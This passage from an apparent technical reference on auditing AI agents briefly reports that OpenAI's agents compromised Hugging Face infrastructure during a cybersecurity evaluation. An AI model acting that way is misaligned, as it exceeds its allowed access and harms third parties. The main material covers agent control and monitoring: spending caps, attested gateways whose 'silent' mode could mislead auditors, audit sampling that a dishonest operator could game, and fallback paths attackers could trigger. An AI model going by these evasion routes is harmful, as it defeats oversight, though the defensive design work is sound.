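Waghmare and Sufi also rated 536 tools on a five-level scale of reversibility. They placed 333 in the lowest class, which includes read-only tools, and 115 in the highest, which includes tools that deliver content to outsiders. These labels are only drafts. When one of the two reviewed a sample of 148 with AI assistance, 75 of the new ratings matched the draft labels. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works on long-running agents.

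### A false price within the limits

For the laptop purchase, the company could set these limits:

- The price tool may supply only a number between $900 and $1,200 per laptop.
- The supplier must be on the list that the database signed.
- The payment gateway refuses any order for a different number of laptops than the forty requested, or for more than $46,000 in total.

These limits stop many attacks. A reply containing instructions isn't a number, a price of $11,000 is outside the range, and a supplier the attacker has just set up isn't on the list.

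Suppose that Birch charges $1,040 and Alder $1,100, and that the tool's operator has a secret deal with Alder. The tool reports Birch's price as $1,140, which is within the range and for an approved supplier. The comparison recommends Alder, the employee sees no reason to object, and the gateway pays $44,000. The company has overpaid by $2,400 even though every check passed.

Whatever prices the tool reports, the limits still keep the order's cost to at most $46,000, which is $4,400 more than the $41,600 Birch would have charged. The company can calculate this maximum without estimating the operator's honesty. The maximum covers only the money spent on this order, not other costs such as those of late delivery. To detect the false price, the company also needs a second source.

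The company could lower the cap to $44,000 and reduce the largest possible overpayment to $2,400, but then it couldn't buy from Alder if Alder raised its price by a dollar. The cap also applies to only one order at a time. If the operator repeats the deception on ten identical orders, the company loses $24,000 without any order exceeding the cap, so it also needs a budget for the whole period.

The hosted model's comparison is harder to confine because the employee reads it. The company could accept only a supplier's name from the model and show her the prices next to it. If the company shows her the full text, the model can write that Birch delivers late, and checking the output's format won't show whether that is true.

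### TRACE and attested sandboxes

An insurer can ask the payment gateway about the cap. But the company's own harness checks the price range, so the insurer has only the company's word that this check was in force. An attested sandbox can provide evidence that it was.

In August, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that it would host TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence), an open specification for records of this kind. A TRACE record combines information about an agent's run into one signed file. According to the *TRACE v0.1* documentation, it includes the following:

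| Part of the record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Agent and model | The agent's identity; the model's provider, name, version and a hash of its weights |
| Environment | The hardware platform and the measurement of the software on it |
| Policy | A hash of the rules, their version, and whether the system enforced them |
| Data | A classification such as "confidential" |
| Tools | A hash of the tool transcript and the number of calls |
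| Supporting evidence | How the software was built, a verifier's judgement, and a link to a transparency log |

*cMCP*, the reference implementation, is a gateway between the agent and its tools. It runs on trusted hardware, which measures the policy before the gateway handles any calls. The gateway checks each call against the policy, then allows, blocks or redacts it and adds the decision to a hash chain. By default, the gateway signs one record per session.

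The gateway has three modes. *Enforcing* blocks forbidden calls, *advisory* logs them but lets them through, and *silent* neither logs nor blocks them. An auditor who checks only the policy's hash could therefore believe that the gateway enforced a rule when it did not. The TRACE record has a field for the mode, so the auditor should check that field too.

In the laptop purchase, only the harness counts the price requests. If the agent can reach the price tool only through the attested gateway, the record could give the insurer a count that the company can't easily change.

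OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, contributed TRACE after developing it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. These developers have a commercial interest in TRACE. AMD and Intel make the chips that produce the evidence, and OPAQUE hopes to sell services based on it. Siddique (2026), OPAQUE's chief platform officer, states this openly in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*. He proposes that anyone should be able to generate the evidence for free, while vouching for it at scale would be a business. He also warns that a format can gradually change to suit its largest implementer. Having a neutral foundation host TRACE reduces that risk, and an insurer can check the signatures without using OPAQUE's services.

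A record from *cMCP* shows which tools the agent called through the gateway and how the policy decided each call. Siddique writes that attestation doesn't prove that the policy is the right one, and that the current design doesn't yet cover the tool's own server. OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, claimed more than the records can show when he said that TRACE would let people "prove what they actually did" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*, 2026).

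The record also does not show whether a tool's answer is true. The gateway would allow a price of $1,040 or $1,140 for Birch, and either record would be valid. The insurer learns that the company limited the price to between $900 and $1,200, which helps it calculate the largest possible loss, but it has no more reason than before to believe the price is correct.

The hardware can also fail. Siddique cites an attack called TEE.fail, in which researchers with physical access used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract attestation keys from fully patched AMD and Intel systems. An insurer who suspects the company itself should therefore ask who has physical access to the machines.

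### Lost functions and failed limits

Containment also blocks purchases the company would have wanted. The laptop agent can't accept a genuine clearance price of $850 or buy from an excellent supplier that isn't on the list yet. *Bounded Agents* reports a loss of 8.6 percentage points from its permission limits in interactive use. The company can send blocked purchases to an employee, but if there are many, she may start approving them without looking.

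The pipeline's design also has to account for limits that fail. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents compromised infrastructure belonging to Hugging Face, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

If the harness enforces every limit, a single flaw in it can remove all of them. The company is safer if the database team controls what the agent can read, a separate gateway checks the prices, and the payment provider applies the spending cap. The company could also pay for laptops from an account that holds only $46,000 and has no overdraft. The bank would then refuse a larger payment even if the harness and the payment gateway both failed.

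## Using the three rules together in one audit trail

A spending limit caps how much the company can lose to a false price, but the company still has to decide whether to place the laptop order and which steps to check first. The three rules suit different decisions. A minimum grade can determine whether an action may go ahead, and estimated probabilities show where checking is most useful. Containment, such as the spending limit, reduces the loss when the grade and the estimate are both wrong.

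Each rule works poorly when used for another's purpose. If the company released orders based on a calculated probability, someone could get an order through by entering 0.99 for a step nobody had audited. Grades are a poor guide to which step to check, because the comparison and the employee's edit both have a grade of 1, but checking one may be far more useful than checking the other. If the company relied only on its spending cap, it could overpay by $2,400 on every order and never look for the cause.

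### The combined procedure

The following procedure is this reference's own synthesis. No standard prescribes it, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Before the agent runs, the company works out the largest loss each kind of action could cause, and sets limits that someone other than the harness enforces.
2. The company sets a minimum grade for each size of possible loss.
3. During the run, the harness records a grade for every step and writes a gap entry wherever evidence is missing.
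4. Before an action with serious consequences, software outside the model compares the lowest grade with the minimum. If the grade is too low, the company can get more evidence, ask a person to approve the exact action, or cancel it.
5. The company uses probabilities to choose which steps to check, both before the action and in a random sample of finished runs.
6. The result of every check goes into the trail as a new entry, and the company revises its estimates and limits.

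The limits come first because they still work if the grades are wrong and the estimates are guesses.

An auditor should be able to repeat the decision in the fourth step. *The verification.\* Constraint Family*, an IETF draft (Krausz, 2026), proposes a signed receipt for this purpose. The receipt contains the input, the result ("act" or "halt") and the version of the rule that connects them, so that anyone relying on it can recompute the result. The trail should also show when an action went ahead without a required approval. Kuehlewind and Birkholz list this among the events that should appear as identifiable records.

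### The gap entry

A gap entry has seven fields: the step, the missing evidence, the reason, what the company relied on instead, the later steps affected, who accepted the gap, and when that acceptance expires. The reason takes one of four values, each of which suggests a different response:

- **Unsupported:** the other party has no means of producing the evidence. The company has to find another source.
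- **Refused:** the other party could produce the evidence but declined. The company can negotiate or change supplier.
- **Lost:** the evidence existed, but its holder no longer has it. The company should look for copies and investigate the loss.
- **Withheld:** the holder has the evidence and won't show it. A contract or a court may be able to compel its release.

A company that hasn't asked which reason applies should record that it doesn't know instead of guessing. A step may also need several entries. For example, the hosted model's provider may be withholding its log of the call and also be unable to attest the weights.

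The entry for the price request in step 2 could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Step | Price request act-2 in run purchase-77, Tuesday, 09:55 |
| Missing evidence | The operator's signature on the reply |
| Reason | Unsupported; the operator confirmed in writing that it has not built signing |
| Relied on instead | The harness's log entry, with a hash of the reply; a check that each price was between $900 and $1,200 |
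| Later steps affected | 3 (comparison), 4 (edit), 5 (order) |
| Accepted by | Head of purchasing, for orders up to $46,000, if a second source confirms the prices before payment |
| Acceptance expires | In six months |

The acceptance expires after six months, so new orders can no longer rely on it, but Tuesday's price request will still lack a signature. The expiry date also means somebody has to ask the operator again whether it has built signing.

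The list of affected steps comes from the pipeline's graph, so it will omit any step whose use of the prices the harness failed to record. The company should also attach the operator's letter to support the reason.

A later check must add an entry that refers to the gap and leave the original entry unchanged. Suppose a second price service confirms the prices at 10:35. The new entry names the service, the prices it covered and the time. If the company instead marked the gap as closed, an auditor couldn't tell whether it had the confirmation before paying or sought it after a complaint. The company also couldn't count how often the price tool fails to provide evidence. And if the second service turned out to be unreliable, the trail wouldn't show the step's grade without that confirmation.

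### What a check is worth

The value of checking an output before acting on it is at most

*V* = *p* · *d* · *L*

where *p* is the probability that the output is bad, *d* is the share of bad outputs the check catches, and *L* is the loss from a bad output that gets through. If *p* is 0.05, the check catches 80 percent and the loss is $10,000, the check is worth up to 0.05 × 0.80 × $10,000 = $400. A spending cap of $1,000 reduces that to $40. A check that costs $100 is therefore a good purchase without the cap and a bad one with it.

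The least certain input is usually *p*. If the company knows nothing about it, the check could be worth anything from nothing to $8,000, or to $800 with the cap. The company can instead solve the formula for the value of *p* at which the check breaks even. Suppose a query to a second price source costs $20 and catches 80 percent of false prices, and a false price costs $2,400. The query pays for itself if more than about 1 percent of orders have a false price. By the earlier calculation, the company would need about 300 clean audits to be 95 percent sure that the tool's error rate was below that. Until it has that many, it should probably pay for the query.

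The other inputs can fail too:

- The detection rate *d* comes from past mistakes, and it drops to zero if the second source copies the first.
- The check has to finish before the payment, or while the company can still get its money back.
- False alarms cost money. If the check holds up 10 percent of sound orders and each delay costs $100, that averages $9.50 per order, which hardly matters beside $400 but takes away almost a quarter of $40.
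- The cap has to cover the whole loss, including repeated orders and costs other than the payment.

For finished runs, the company has to decide how many steps to re-check. Suppose 5 of 100 steps are bad and an auditor re-checks 20 chosen at random. The auditor misses all five only if they are all among the 80 steps left out, so the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.68

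The auditor would have to re-check 45 steps to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the five bad steps. If only one step is bad, a sample of 20 has a 20 percent chance of finding it. When five are bad, finding at least one is much easier than finding them all, since a sample of 20 has only about a one in 5,000 chance of including all five.

The 68 percent chance holds only if re-checking a bad step always reveals it. If re-checks catch only 80 percent of the bad steps they examine, the chance falls to 59 percent. The calculation also fails if the sample is predictable, because a dishonest operator could then cheat only on the other 80 steps. The auditor should therefore draw the sample after the company has given an outside party a hash of the finished log. Even then, the sample cannot include steps that the harness never logged.

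Random sampling also puts most of the checking effort into steps where little can go wrong. The company can check the steps with the most at stake every time and sample the rest at random. But it shouldn't use the failure rate among the steps it picked for their risk to estimate the rate for all steps.

### The laptop order under the procedure

Suppose the company allows orders up to $1,000 at grade 0, requires grade 1 for orders up to $50,000, and requires grade 2 for larger orders. It pays for laptops from an account that holds $46,000, and the gateway accepts only orders for forty laptops from an approved supplier.

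On Tuesday, the agent prepares an order for forty laptops from Alder at $1,100 each. The first four steps have grades of 3, 0, 1 and 1, with the price request the only step at 0, so the order has a grade of 0 and the gateway holds it. The company asks a second service for both suppliers' prices, with an independent notary vouching for the reply, and gets the same figures: $1,040 for Birch and $1,100 for Alder. Once the company records the check, the price step counts as 2 and the order as 1.

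That is enough to release the order, but another check may still be worthwhile. The comparison and the employee's edit have the same grade. The company has software match the prices in the comparison against the notarised reply, which costs almost nothing. The employee's edit added $2,400 to the bill by removing Birch, the cheaper supplier. If one such removal in ten is a mistake, and asking the employee would reveal half of those mistakes, asking is worth 0.10 × 0.50 × $2,400 = $120. It takes two minutes of her time, so the company asks, and she answers that Birch delivered late last year. The gateway then shows her the supplier, quantity and price, records her approval and pays Alder.

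A month later, the auditor discovers that the second price service resells the first one's data. The auditor records this in a new entry, which returns the price step and the order to grade 0. Because the two services share data, the assumption that the check would catch 80 percent of false prices was also wrong. The grade and the estimate were both wrong, but the company still could not have paid more than $46,000. The auditor can see from the gap entry which later steps relied on the prices, and from the check's timestamp that the company had tried to confirm them before it paid.

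The rules differ in what they need and how they go wrong:

| | Weakest-link rule | Probabilistic rule | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required inputs | A complete graph of the steps and a grade for each | An estimate for each step, and how failures depend on one another | Limits that someone can enforce, and the largest loss within them |
| An unknown step | Gets a grade of 0 | Widens the range, often down to 0 | Counts as hostile |
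| Long chains | The grade soon falls to 0 | The range widens until it says little | The cap holds, but repeated actions need a shared budget |
| Typical error | Blocks a sound output, or misses a weak step left out of the graph | Gives a precise figure based on guesses or on a record that no longer applies | Lets a false value through within the limits |
| Main cost | Blocked work, or more evidence for weak steps | Regular audits | Legitimate actions the agent can no longer take |

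### Payment rules that vary the evidence

European Union payment law already requires different evidence at different levels of risk. Under Delegated Regulation 2018/389, a bank or other payment provider must normally apply strong customer authentication, in which the payer proves their identity in two independent ways, such as with a password and a phone. The regulation contains a version of all three rules, though it wasn't written for AI agents. Authentication is the minimum evidence, and exemptions from it depend on measured fraud and the payment amount.

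A provider may skip authentication for an online payment of up to €30 if the payer's earlier payments since the last authentication total at most €100 or number at most five. It may also skip authentication for larger payments it judges low-risk, if its fraud rate is low enough. For payments up to €250, the rate must be below 0.06 percent, according to a question submitted to the European Banking Authority (EBA). The provider must also look for warning signs such as malware or an unusual location. If its fraud rate exceeds the limit for two quarters in a row, it loses this exemption until the rate has stayed within the limit for a quarter.

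The regulation has no exemption for evidence that is missing because something broke. Vixio's *EBA Q&As Aim To Enhance Both Security And Usability In European Payments* reports that the EBA confirmed this for phones used as card terminals, even during cyberattacks. A company could adopt the same policy for gaps marked "lost", so that nobody can use an outage to avoid a check.

Providers must also record how many payments used each exemption and how much fraud occurred under each. The laptop company could similarly track how often orders with each kind of gap entry turn out badly, which would give it a better estimate of *p* than a guess. The low-value exemption wouldn't apply to a $44,000 order, but a separate one covers dedicated corporate payment systems if the authorities consider them at least as secure.

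The newer rules for agent payments depend more on whether a person is present than on the amount. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses *mandates*, which are signed records of what a user allows an agent to buy and pay. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a user who is present sees the exact purchase and signs it. A user who won't be present signs constraints, and the agent later signs the final purchase with a key named in the user's mandate. According to AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the constraints can include an amount range, a list of payees, a date range and a total budget.

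AP2's *Agent Authorization* requires a merchant or payment company to treat any constraint it doesn't recognise as failed. The user can then approve the exact purchase directly, or the parties can use an ordinary checkout without the agent. They can also use ordinary checkout if the other side doesn't support mandates, but a mandate with an invalid signature ends the attempt. Whoever checks a mandate must return a signed receipt whether they accept or reject it. The receipt gives an error code, so it covers a gap entry's missing-evidence field and part of its reason field, but it has no field for who accepted a fallback or for how long.

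If a pipeline falls back to a weaker procedure when evidence is missing, an attacker can remove the evidence to trigger the fallback. The *AP2 Mandates Extension* to the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for online shopping, prevents this once both sides have declared support for mandates. The merchant must then reject any purchase without a mandate, and neither side may return to the ordinary checkout. But a shopping platform that never declares support gets the ordinary checkout from the start, so a merchant who wants this protection for every expensive order needs its own rule.

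The same extension could give the laptop company more trustworthy prices than its price tool does, because it requires merchants to sign every checkout they return. If Alder and Birch both supported it, the agent could open a checkout with each, keep both signed prices, and complete only one checkout. The company would then need the price tool only to find suppliers.

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a draft specification, sets a different time limit for each kind of permission. A user's signature lasts about 15 minutes if it approves an exact purchase, and 24 hours to 30 days if it approves a set of constraints. The agent's signature on the final purchase lasts about five minutes. Software can enforce limits on the amount and the merchant, but brand, colour and size serve only as context, so an agent could stay within the enforced limits and still buy the wrong laptop. Nishant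 Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards, writes that Google and Mastercard have contributed both designs to the alliance for standardisation.

When a budget covers several purchases, someone has to keep a running total across merchants as well as check that the mandate is valid. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of an agent that may spend $300 a month on groceries. The fourth purchase can break the limit even though the payment credential is still valid and the merchant has done nothing wrong. In September, EMVCo (2026), the card industry's technical body, proposed shared "Intent Services" to keep this total, in a draft open for comment until the end of that month.

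One scheme already in use does not allow missing evidence. Visa reports that every transaction completed in its Agentic Ready programme used a payment passkey that linked it to a verified user and an explicit instruction. This is simpler to audit than a set of tiers, but it rules out purchases for which nobody is available to give the instruction.

None of these schemes settles who pays when a purchase goes wrong. AP2 specifies how to check mandates and receipts as evidence in a dispute but leaves the resolution to others, and *Verifiable Intent* doesn't cover disputes. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that shoppers' grounds for disputing an agent's purchase differ between credit and debit cards. An enforcement attorney from New York said at the November event that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds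 its instructions. The "accepted by" field in a gap entry therefore names who is responsible for the gap within the company, but it doesn't bind a bank, supplier or insurer that never agreed to it.
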